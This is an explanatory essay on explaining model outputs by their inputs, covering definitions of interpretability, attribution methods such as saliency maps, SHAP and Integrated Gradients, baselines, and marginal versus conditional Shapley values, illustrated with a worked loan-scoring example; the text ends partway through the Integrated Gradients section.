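# Explaining a model's output by its inputs: what it means, how it is done, and what it leaves unexplained

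## What interpretability means when it concerns inputs and outputs

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. One branch studies how the inputs affect the output, such as which entries on a loan application lowered the applicant's score, which region of an X-ray image led to a diagnosis, or which sentence of a prompt shaped a chatbot's answer. The law sometimes requires this kind of explanation. American lenders, for example, must disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites this rule as one reason to settle what words like "interpretable" mean. People can read the effect of each input directly from a simple model's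 formula, but not from a large neural network's, so researchers have spent more than a decade building methods to estimate it.

### A model as a function

A trained model is a function, a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. In their survey of methods for scoring inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write this function as f(x), where x is a list of numbers and f(x) is a single number, such as a credit score. A feature is one part of the input that a method can score separately. It can be a column in a table, a region of an image, a sentence, or a token (a word or piece of a word). A classifier that chooses among a thousand kinds of object outputs one number for each kind, so when we ask how its inputs affect its output, we have to specify which kind we mean.

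For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output rises or falls as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

In a linear model, the simplest transparent case, the output is a constant plus each feature's value times a fixed weight. Suppose a lender computes a credit score as 10, plus 0.5 for every thousand dollars of income, minus 2 for every late payment. An applicant who earns 40 thousand dollars and has made three late payments gets 24:

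| | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 10 |
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Late payments | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| Credit score | | | 24 |

Income added 20 points and late payments subtracted 6. The gradient is the pair of weights, 0.5 and −2, which are the same for every applicant.

Even this reading depends on how the inputs are recorded and which ones the model includes. If the lender records income as the difference from an average of 30 thousand dollars and raises the constant to 25, every applicant keeps the same score, but the income part of this applicant's score drops from 20 points to 5. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weakened immune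 system.

A further difficulty arises when features interact. Suppose the lender also subtracts 0.1 times income times late payments. The applicant's score falls by another 12 points, to 12. Those 12 points come from income and late payments jointly, and the formula gives no way to divide them between the two. The gradient now also varies from person to person. One more late payment lowers this applicant's score by 6 points, but it lowers the score of someone who earns 20 thousand dollars by only 4. A neural network contains a huge number of such interactions, so its users need a method for working out each feature's contribution.

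### Competing definitions

Researchers do not agree on what to call the knowledge that such a method supplies. Lipton found that many papers claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term, and he divided the notion into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. It can apply to the whole model, when a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time (simulatability); to the parts, when each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability); or to the training procedure, when there is, for instance, a proof that it settles on a unique solution. A post-hoc explanation is information that people extract from a model after training, and it may not show how the model works. Examples include heatmaps of influential pixels and sentences that a second model generates to justify the first model's output.

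Lipton concluded from this division that, in some senses of interpretability, linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks, contrary to popular belief. A linear model with thousands of columns is too big for anyone to step through, and one with heavily engineered columns has parts that mean nothing to a reader.

Broniatowski uses the terms differently. An explanation describes the internal steps that produced an output, and is mostly useful to technical people who want to repair or improve the system. An interpretation gives the output's meaning to its user, in light of what the user is trying to do. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. A list of influential inputs fits neither definition well. The rejected applicant can learn something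 from it about how the score came about, but nothing about the steps, and it has practical meaning only for someone who knows what a late payment is and how to avoid the next one.

*What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), defines an interpretable model as one that lets users trace the reasoning process or understand which inputs influenced the output and why. The "or" matters because users can do one without the other. They may know, for example, that late payments lowered a score without being able to trace any step of the computation.

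Sarpong and Commey separate three terms that other writers often use interchangeably. Interpretability is a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation is a broad category that also includes rules, similar cases and counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the outcome). Attribution is narrower and means dividing one prediction among the features, usually by giving each a number. Lipton therefore counts a heatmap as a form of interpretability, while Sarpong and Commey count it as an attribution that has no bearing on whether the model is interpretable. Much of this disagreement is about words, but it means that the claim "our model is interpretable" carries almost no information unless the term is defined, as Lipton also recommended.

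For questions about inputs, a narrower standard is enough. The relation between input and output is transparent when someone can correctly say which inputs the output depended on, and how. An account that merely sounds plausible does not meet this standard, and neither does a bare list of inputs. "Late payments mattered", for example, leaves out whether they helped or hurt, by how much, and whether the effect depended on income. The standard does not require knowledge of the mechanism. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt makes a similar distinction between a model's functionality (the calculations inside it) and its behaviour (the outputs it produces), and notes that one can explain a piece of behaviour without understanding all the relationships and weights within the model.

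### One output, the whole model, the data and the internals

An attribution explains one output, so researchers call it a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. In the lender's original linear model the two are closely related, because each late payment lowers every applicant's score by 2 points, and this applicant lost 6 points for three late payments. When features interact, no single figure holds for every applicant, and an average over all applicants can hide a feature that decides the outcome for a few. Lipton warns of the same problem with images, where moving a single pixel may produce a very different heatmap.

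Scoring the training data is a separate task. The input includes the applicant's late payments but not the records of past borrowers that the lender used to fit the weights. An attribution takes the fitted function as given and divides one of its outputs among the input features, whereas a score for a past borrower's record would measure how that record affected the fitted function. Some methods show users other cases that the model treats as similar to theirs, as a doctor might cite earlier patients, but these comparisons do not show which features of the user's own case affected the output. Researchers can also score internal parts of a network, such as single neurons or small groups of connected parts called circuits, to describe its mechanism.

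These are all facts about a model, and a correct account of a model can be a poor guide to the world. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model for predicting death from pneumonia gave asthma patients a lower risk. Asthma did lower the model's output, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the scores to decide who needed care would therefore have endangered asthma patients. Oh and Jin (2026) make the general point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation identifies which features the model relies on, and greater precision only improves the description of the model.

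### The main methods, and the case for doing without them

The best-known methods for scoring the inputs of opaque models appeared between 2013 and 2017. Saliency maps (Simonyan and colleagues, 2013) use the gradient to mark the pixels that most affect an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) passes the output backwards through a network one layer at a time. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. Integrated Gradients (2017) adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), post-hoc methods appeal partly because they can be applied to any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

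Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against relying on explanations of black box models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She advised building models that people can read in the first place. One example in her paper is a scoring system, a linear model with small whole-number weights, that an algorithm produced to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having two or more prior arrests and another for being released between the ages of 18 and 24. If the person meets no other condition, the total is two points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%, compared with 26.9% for zero points.

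Rudin first argued that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are structured and the columns meaningful. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a machine-learned list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. In a project on electrical-grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team made larger gains when it could read a model, find faults in the data and try again.

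Rudin used "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. Such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original everywhere would be the original, and nobody would need the opaque version. They can also match the original's outputs while naming the wrong inputs. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin used, so an imitation that uses race could predict the model's outputs fairly well. Its users would conclude that the model had labelled someone a risk for being black, when the model had never received that information. An explanation can also be accurate but give very little information. Rudin showed two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same. They showed which parts of the image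 the network used, but not how it used them.

Philosophers have replied mainly to the charge that these explanations are false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gave the fullest reply, arguing that methods such as LIME work much like idealised models in science, which misrepresent their targets on purpose and still give people a high degree of understanding. Fleisher therefore sees no objection in principle to explanations that simplify. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replied directly to Rudin on similar grounds, observing that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, added that a readable model also simplifies the world, but made the defence conditional on users knowing where an explanation departs from the model.

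That condition is especially important when the question is about inputs. A physicist who ignores friction knows what is missing, but the user of an imitation model that names race has no warning of the error, which concerns the inputs the explanation was supposed to identify. Rudin's dilemma applies only to a second model that has to stand in for the first everywhere. In the lender's model with the interaction, "a fourth late payment would lower this applicant's score by 6 points" is exactly true, even though it is far from reproducing the model. Rudin also conceded that imperfect explanations can be useful. She described a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the equipment used rather than the patient's health, and thought that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

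Other researchers' evidence on accuracy is mixed, and the gaps are mostly small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque ensembles (models that pool many smaller ones) beat decision trees and rule lists by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that simple models were not inherently more explainable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, which sums one curve per feature. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) Whether a difference of 0.017 justifies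 an opaque model surely depends on the decision. These results all concern tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when datasets are small. Rudin granted that deep learning had brought major gains on images.

A simple form does not guarantee a readable model either. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) examined additive models that also include terms for pairs of features. The field regards these models as "glass boxes" because a user can plot every term, but Koike found that in practice the plots are so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Sometimes a readable model is not an option. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that people who need to understand an existing system they cannot rebuild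 can use only post-hoc methods.

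## Deciding what is asked: influence in which sense, of which parts, compared with what

The claim that income drove a credit score can be true in one sense and false in another, and a model with only two features is enough to show it. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income as x1 and repayment record as x2, both on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and computes a loan score:

f = min(1, x1 + 2·x2)

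The repayment record counts twice as much as income, and no score can exceed 1. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. One applicant has the best value on both features, x = (1, 1). Her weighted sum is 3, which the cap reduces to 1, so she gets the loan.

### Four senses of influence

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. It is measured by the gradient, which for this applicant is zero for both features. If her income value fell from 1 to 0.99, the sum would fall from 3 to 2.99 and the score would still be 1. Large networks have flat regions like this too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as a blank image gradually turns into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then levels off, so at the finished photograph the gradients can be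 small even for pixels that the network depends on heavily.

A feature's contribution is its share of the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, the reference input used for comparison. If the baseline is (0, 0), the score there is 0, which leaves 1 point to divide between income and repayment record. Contributions that add up to this difference satisfy completeness, but completeness fixes only their total. Ablation, which replaces a feature with its baseline value and runs the model again, does not tell us how to divide the point here. Without income the score is min(1, 0 + 2) = 1, and without the repayment record it is min(1, 1 + 0) = 1. Each ablation has an effect of 0, yet removing both features lowers the score by 1. We therefore need a further rule, and two such rules, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, divide the point differently.

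Sufficiency and necessity concern the decision instead of the score. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take within a stated range. A feature is necessary if removing it alone changes the decision. Here income is sufficient for approval, because x1 = 1 gives a score of 1 for any repayment record between 0 and 1. The repayment record is also sufficient by itself, so neither feature is necessary.

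| Sense | Question about one feature | Answer for the applicant at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Does a slight change alter the score? | No, for either feature |
| Contribution | What is its share of the difference from the baseline (0, 0)? | The shares total 1; the split depends on the rule |
| Sufficiency | Does it secure approval alone? | Yes, for either feature |
| Necessity | Does removing it alone change the decision? | No, for either feature |

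An analyst could therefore truthfully report either that neither feature mattered or that each was enough to decide the case. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) used a similar example, a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, to criticise a common way of grading attributions. Graders remove the highest-scoring pixels first and look for a steep drop in the output, which rewards finding necessary features and can overlook sufficient ones. The paper also tested the reverse, adding the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image to see how quickly the output recovered. Of the attribution methods it tried on image classifiers, some did better on necessity and others on sufficiency, and none was always the best at both. Attribution methods may therefore disagree partly because they suit different senses of influence.

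Adding pixels to a blank image is a weaker test of sufficiency than the definition above, because it checks only one setting of the remaining features, whereas a sufficient set must guarantee the output for every setting in the range. Whether a set is sufficient therefore also depends on the range. If the lender recorded heavy debts as negative income, down to −2, a perfect repayment record would no longer guarantee approval, because −2 + 2 = 0.

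### Sufficient reasons

Logicians have worked out the strict version in detail. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a logical formula over yes-or-no features. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the person's own characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the rest are, with no superfluous members: drop any one and the guarantee fails. In their example, a college admits people who passed its entrance exam and who also have applied before, have high grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. He has two sufficient reasons:

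- He passed the exam and has applied before.
- He passed the exam and has work experience.

The exam appears in both, so it is a necessary characteristic. Darwiche and Hirth prove that losing one necessary characteristic, with everything else unchanged, always changes the decision, but losing two may not. They give a formula that accepts anyone with X, Y and Z, and also anyone with Z but neither X nor Y. Someone with all three is rejected after losing only X or only Y, but is still accepted after losing both, for a new reason.

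Greg's complete reason joins his sufficient reasons with an "or". He passed the exam, and he had either applied before or had work experience. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. Susan, a first-time applicant with no work experience, got in because she passed the exam and had high grades. They would not use "because" for Greg or the loan applicant, who each have more than one sufficient reason. The loan applicant's income and repayment record are separate sufficient reasons with nothing in common, so an explanation that names only one of them is correct but leaves out the other.

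Cases like hers need a definition of necessity that applies to groups of characteristics. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a necessary reason is a minimal set of characteristics that is essential to sustaining the decision. One college applicant in that paper has two sufficient reasons: a failed interview with a failed essay, and a failed interview with a low test score and medium grades. The necessary reasons are the failed interview by itself, the failed essay with the low test score, and the failed essay with the medium grades. To overturn the decision, the applicant has to change everything in at least one of these sets. The loan applicant's only necessary reason is income and repayment record together.

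Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to compute sufficient sets for models such as neural networks. They translate the model into constraints that an automated solver can process, and begin with every feature fixed at its actual value. They then release the features one at a time, each time using the solver to check whether any values of the released features would change the prediction. If some would, they fix the feature again. After one check per feature, the features still fixed form a sufficient set with no superfluous members. The result can depend on the order. In the loan model, releasing income first leaves the repayment record as the explanation, and releasing the repayment record first leaves income. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder, and in the worst case the number of solver calls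 grows exponentially. In later work, Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no superfluous members. By that standard both loan features are relevant, although ablating either one alone has no effect.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that the literature also calls these sets abductive explanations, and it adds a more general kind of reason that can be weaker and convey more about the decision. In the loan model, "her income value was 1" guarantees approval, but so does "her income value was at least 0.5", and only the second statement gives the applicant an idea of how far her income value could have dropped with approval still guaranteed.

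### Actual causes

Philosophers of causation have long studied outcomes with two causes, each of which would have been enough, such as a house that burns down after two people set fire to it. The simplest test of a cause, whether the outcome would have failed to occur without it, clears both arsonists. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2005 that handles these cases. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

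1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which changing the facts would have changed the outcome. With the facts unchanged, the outcome would still have occurred under that setting, even if some of the other variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If the loan applicant's repayment record is set to 0, she scores 1 with her income and 0 without it. Her income is therefore an actual cause of the approval, and by the same argument so is her repayment record.

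Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 by requiring that the other variables stay at their actual values. With the repayment record held at 1, no change to income can lead to a refusal, so income is not a cause on its own. It is part of the cause, which is income and the repayment record together. The model behaves the same way under both definitions, which differ only in what counts as a cause. When explaining a model's output, it is safer to state what changed and what stayed fixed than to rely on the word "cause".

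### Who needs which sense

An auditor who checks whether a model uses a forbidden feature cannot rely on removing it from one applicant's file. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second college that also accepts a rich hometown as one of its extra conditions. Susan comes from a rich hometown, but removing it changes nothing because her grades would have been enough without it. Her sufficient reasons still include "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown", which proves the college would treat some other applicants differently because of where they live. Sufficient sets suit the auditor because they can reveal how the model uses a feature even when that feature did not change the decision being examined.

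A rejected applicant mostly wants to know what to change. This is a question about necessity, and answering it requires a baseline that was approved. Suppose a second applicant to the lender has x = (0.2, 0.1) and scores 0.4. Replacing either value with 1 would get her approved, so relative to the successful applicant at (1, 1), each low value is necessary for the refusal. Relative to (0, 0), neither is necessary, because replacing either value with 0 only lowers her score.

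She also needs a list she can act on. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that an explanation for a loan applicant should contain no false positives, since acting on a listed feature ought to change the outcome, and should perhaps be short. A scientist examining a model of protein interactions may prefer a longer list with some false positives, because scientists can use domain knowledge to rule those out but not to recover a lead the list omits.

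A developer often needs sensitivity, for instance to find out whether small errors in the data would change a score. For the second applicant, raising the income value by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the score, and raising the repayment value by the same amount adds 0.02. For the first applicant both figures are zero, from which the developer can learn that the cap gives all strong applicants the same score. A developer who wants to know where a surprising score came from needs contributions instead, because a gradient describes only how the score changes near the input.

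### Pixels or regions, tokens or sentences

In each of these senses, the answer depends on how we divide the input into parts. If we treat the loan application as two features, neither is necessary. If we group them into a single feature called "finances", that feature is both necessary and sufficient, and it gets the full point of contribution, even though the model is the same. The grouped answer is less informative because it leaves out that either feature alone would have been enough.

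The same thing happens when a prompt states a fact twice. Removing either sentence may leave a chatbot's answer unchanged, and scores for single sentences would then suggest that the fact was irrelevant. Removing both together would show that the answer depends on it. Units can also be too small to make sense alone. In "the film was not bad", removing "not" reverses the meaning and removing "bad" leaves a fragment, so separate scores for the two words reflect the model's output on those altered sentences. Scoring the whole phrase avoids this, but scoring the whole review would not show which phrase mattered.

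Neighbouring pixels in an image carry nearly the same information, and changing one of them seldom matters. Wang and colleagues note that maps of per-pixel importance do not show how pixels relate to one another. One remedy is to score regions. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides the image into segments, then adds up the pixel scores in each segment and divides by its area. Because the total is divided by area, a segment of 10 pixels with a total score of 1 ranks above a segment of 100 pixels with a total of 2.

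Tables also require choices about what counts as a feature. A lender may store an applicant's profession as twenty yes-or-no columns, one for each profession. Blanking the column marked yes produces a person with no profession, whereas treating all twenty columns as one feature makes it possible to swap one profession for another. Sensitivity also depends on the unit of measurement. The gradient for temperature is 1.8 times as large in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, because a degree Celsius is a larger change. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) include among the desirable properties of an attribution that switching between such scales leaves the scores unchanged.

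A sensible unit matches the question and is something a person could change or leave out in practice. An applicant can improve a repayment record but not the third of its twelve columns. When several groupings are reasonable, comparing their results can reveal redundancy like the loan model's.

### Choosing a baseline

Most models cannot process a missing feature. The loan formula needs two numbers, so "without income" has to mean "with some other income". The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, most commonly zero.

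Zero often carries a meaning of its own. In a medical model, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, a blood sugar level of 0 does not represent missing information, since it would be fatal. If a patient's record did show 0, a method that multiplies by the distance from a zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance at all. Images have the same problem. With an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up the object in the picture. The article tries several replacements, and each has its own weakness:

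- The valid image farthest from the original avoids the blind spot for black, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it favours pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.
- Random noise can match some pixels by chance and hide them, although averaging over many noisy images reduces this.

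In tables, the average of each column is a popular baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as when gender is recorded as 0 or 1. With a baseline of averages, the score for gender no longer depends on which gender is 0. A person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both, which is reasonable if the question is why this person differs from the average. These zeros do not mean that the model ignores height and weight.

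For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the choice of baseline determines how much there is to explain:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Left to be shared out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The row for (1, 0) compares her with someone who has the same income and the worst repayment record. That person also scores 1, so there is no difference to explain, and the row does not show that her features were unimportant. The baseline (0.5, 0) scores exactly 0.5, which is already enough for approval. Comparing her with it can help explain why she scored higher than a borderline applicant, but not why the lender approved her instead of turning her down. Of these three baselines, only (0, 0) would be refused.

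Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get no score, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They add that choosing the baseline and understanding its effect is extra work for the user. The loan baseline would be wrong for an auditor, since it would hide any effect of age.

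### Averages over other people

When no single baseline stands out, we can average over many in two ways, which agree only when the features are independent of one another. In both, the features in a set S keep their actual values, and we treat the rest as absent.

| Meaning of "absent" | Output when only the features in S are present |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Run the model with the absent features at their baseline values |
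| Marginal | Average the model's output over values of the absent features from the whole population, ignoring S |
| Conditional | Average the output over people who have the same values as this person on S |

Suppose we keep an applicant's high income and treat her repayment record as absent. The marginal approach replaces it with records from all past applicants, including those with low incomes. The conditional approach uses only records from applicants who earn as much as she does.

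Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which this matters. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data, half the people have (x1, x2) = (0, 0) and half have (1, 1). For a person at (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain. Under the marginal definition, learning x2 never changes the expected output, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the full 0.5. Under the conditional definition, learning x2 = 1 first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it implies that x1 = 1, while learning it after x1 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x2 a score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, half of the total credit.

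The marginal definition leaves open how to fill in values when several features are absent. We can take the values together from one real person, or take each from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the results differ. For the model x1·x2 and the same half-and-half data, taking the values together gives an average output of 0.5, while taking them separately gives 0.25, because a one is sometimes paired with a zero. The amount left to explain at (1, 1) is then 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

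### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal definition is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income may well be tied to their repayment record, but typing in a different income leaves the repayment record in the program unchanged. The inputs cause the output, so to measure the effect of one input we should set it and let the others vary as they usually do. They were criticizing the theoretical justification of SHAP, which used the conditional definition and treated the marginal one as a convenient approximation. In their view the approximation was correct and the theory was mistaken, so researchers who improved the conditional estimates were making the method worse.

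Sundararajan and Najmi reached similar conclusions about the conditional definition. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model gave zero weight to seven of the ten features, but the conditional scores for those seven were not zero. An auditor who required a model to ignore a feature could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses it, which is close to the error Rudin warned of with race.

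The conditional definition also works poorly when data are sparse. If no past patient shares this patient's exact values, the group of matching people contains only the patient, and every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produces this result, making sex and body mass index look equally important. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

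In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that marginal scores are true to the model, conditional scores are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the purpose. They tested each kind of score on a task that seemed to suit it.

For the model's side, they used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a model that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds that they measured. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how far the output falls when the feature is set to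 the average, so the marginal ranking was almost bound to do better. The experiment does illustrate that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores.

As an example where the aim is to explain the data, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal scores improved when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the conditional scores required took six hours. For a scientist, then, the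 case for conditional scores depends partly on having chosen a model that discards correlated features.

Some of the disagreement is about whether it is a fault or an advantage for a score to give importance to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through substitutes, though they concede that an ordinary analysis of correlations can do that too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the debate over indirect influence and finds serious difficulties on both sides.

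The marginal definition (or a fixed baseline) is better for identifying which inputs an output depended on, because it never credits a feature that the model does not use. A conditional score measures how much knowing the feature helps someone predict the output. An auditor may want both, but the conditional score is not evidence that the model received the feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) instead uses conditional scores throughout, arguing that baselines and marginal averages overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure of the data.

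*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an option between these two, with scores that use knowledge of how features affect one another in the world. If higher income improves repayment records, then setting income also shifts the repayment record, and income gets credit for both its direct and its indirect effect. This requires a causal account of the features, which a lender may not have. It has also made the terminology confusing, because "interventional" now has two meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for the marginal definition, because that definition intervenes on the program's inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for values that follow the causal structure of the data. A reader who sees the word in a software manual needs to check which meaning applies.

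### Inputs that never occur

The main drawback of the marginal definition is that it runs the model on inputs unlike any in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) identifies this as an important difference between the two approaches. If we swap features between people at random, we may create a two-metre adult who weighs 30 kilograms. Fixed baselines can also create unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that, with a black baseline, removing a photograph's features one at a time produces mixtures of black and original pixels. The model will return a number for such inputs, but its training has not constrained that number.

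Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional scores in risk management for this reason, and that Frye and colleagues proposed filling in absent features only with values that keep the whole input realistic. Both proposals again require modeling how features occur together. Unrealistic inputs also affect sufficient sets, because a guarantee that covers every combination of values can fail on one that no applicant will ever have. The explanation then has to include extra features to rule that combination out.

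How much this matters depends on who is asking. A developer worried about corrupted records or deliberate manipulation should want to know how the model treats strange inputs, since it may receive some. An applicant has little use for a score that depends on how the model would treat a person who could not exist. If the features are nearly independent, the problem largely disappears, and so does the gap between marginal and conditional scores. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, though a score for such a factor helps an applicant only if she can tell what the factor represents.

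## Computing influence from gradients

Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the result. The same pass can continue to the inputs, giving the gradient for every feature in one run, whether the input is a loan application with two features or a photograph with a hundred thousand pixels. Ablation needs a separate run for each feature removed, so gradients take far less computation, and several methods compute their scores from them.

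### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of a photograph. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S for a class:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Each colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and the saliency map shows the largest of their three gradients, ignoring signs. It marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The team used these maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on the positions of objects, while the team's network was trained only on image labels. The maps therefore carried information about where the object was, although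 a network can also rely on the background.

For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the plain gradient is zero for both features. The loan score, min(1, x1 + 2·x2), has a gradient of (1, 2) below the cap and (0, 0) above it, where she is. The gradient therefore can't rank the features or divide between them the one point by which her score exceeds the score at (0, 0). This is called the saturation problem. Once features have pushed the output onto a flat stretch, their gradients vanish, however much they contributed to getting it there. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with almost the same model, whose output stops growing once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1.

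### Multiplying by the input

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

gradient × input = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, this equals weight times value. It also works for the second loan applicant, at (0.2, 0.1), whose weighted sum is well below the cap. Her scores are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which add up to her loan score of 0.4. For the applicant at (1, 1), both products are still zero.

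The scores can also jump. Someone at (0.33, 0.33) has a loan score of 0.99, and gradient × input gives 0.33 to income and 0.66 to the repayment record. At (0.34, 0.34) the loan score is 1, but both features get zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out another side effect of multiplying by the input, this time in images. The maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white shows up in the product even if the gradients have no edge there.

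### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the applicant's own position misses everything that happened on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore proposed collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If α is the fraction of the way travelled, the point reached is x′ + α(x − x′), and the score for feature i is

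IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the feature moved.

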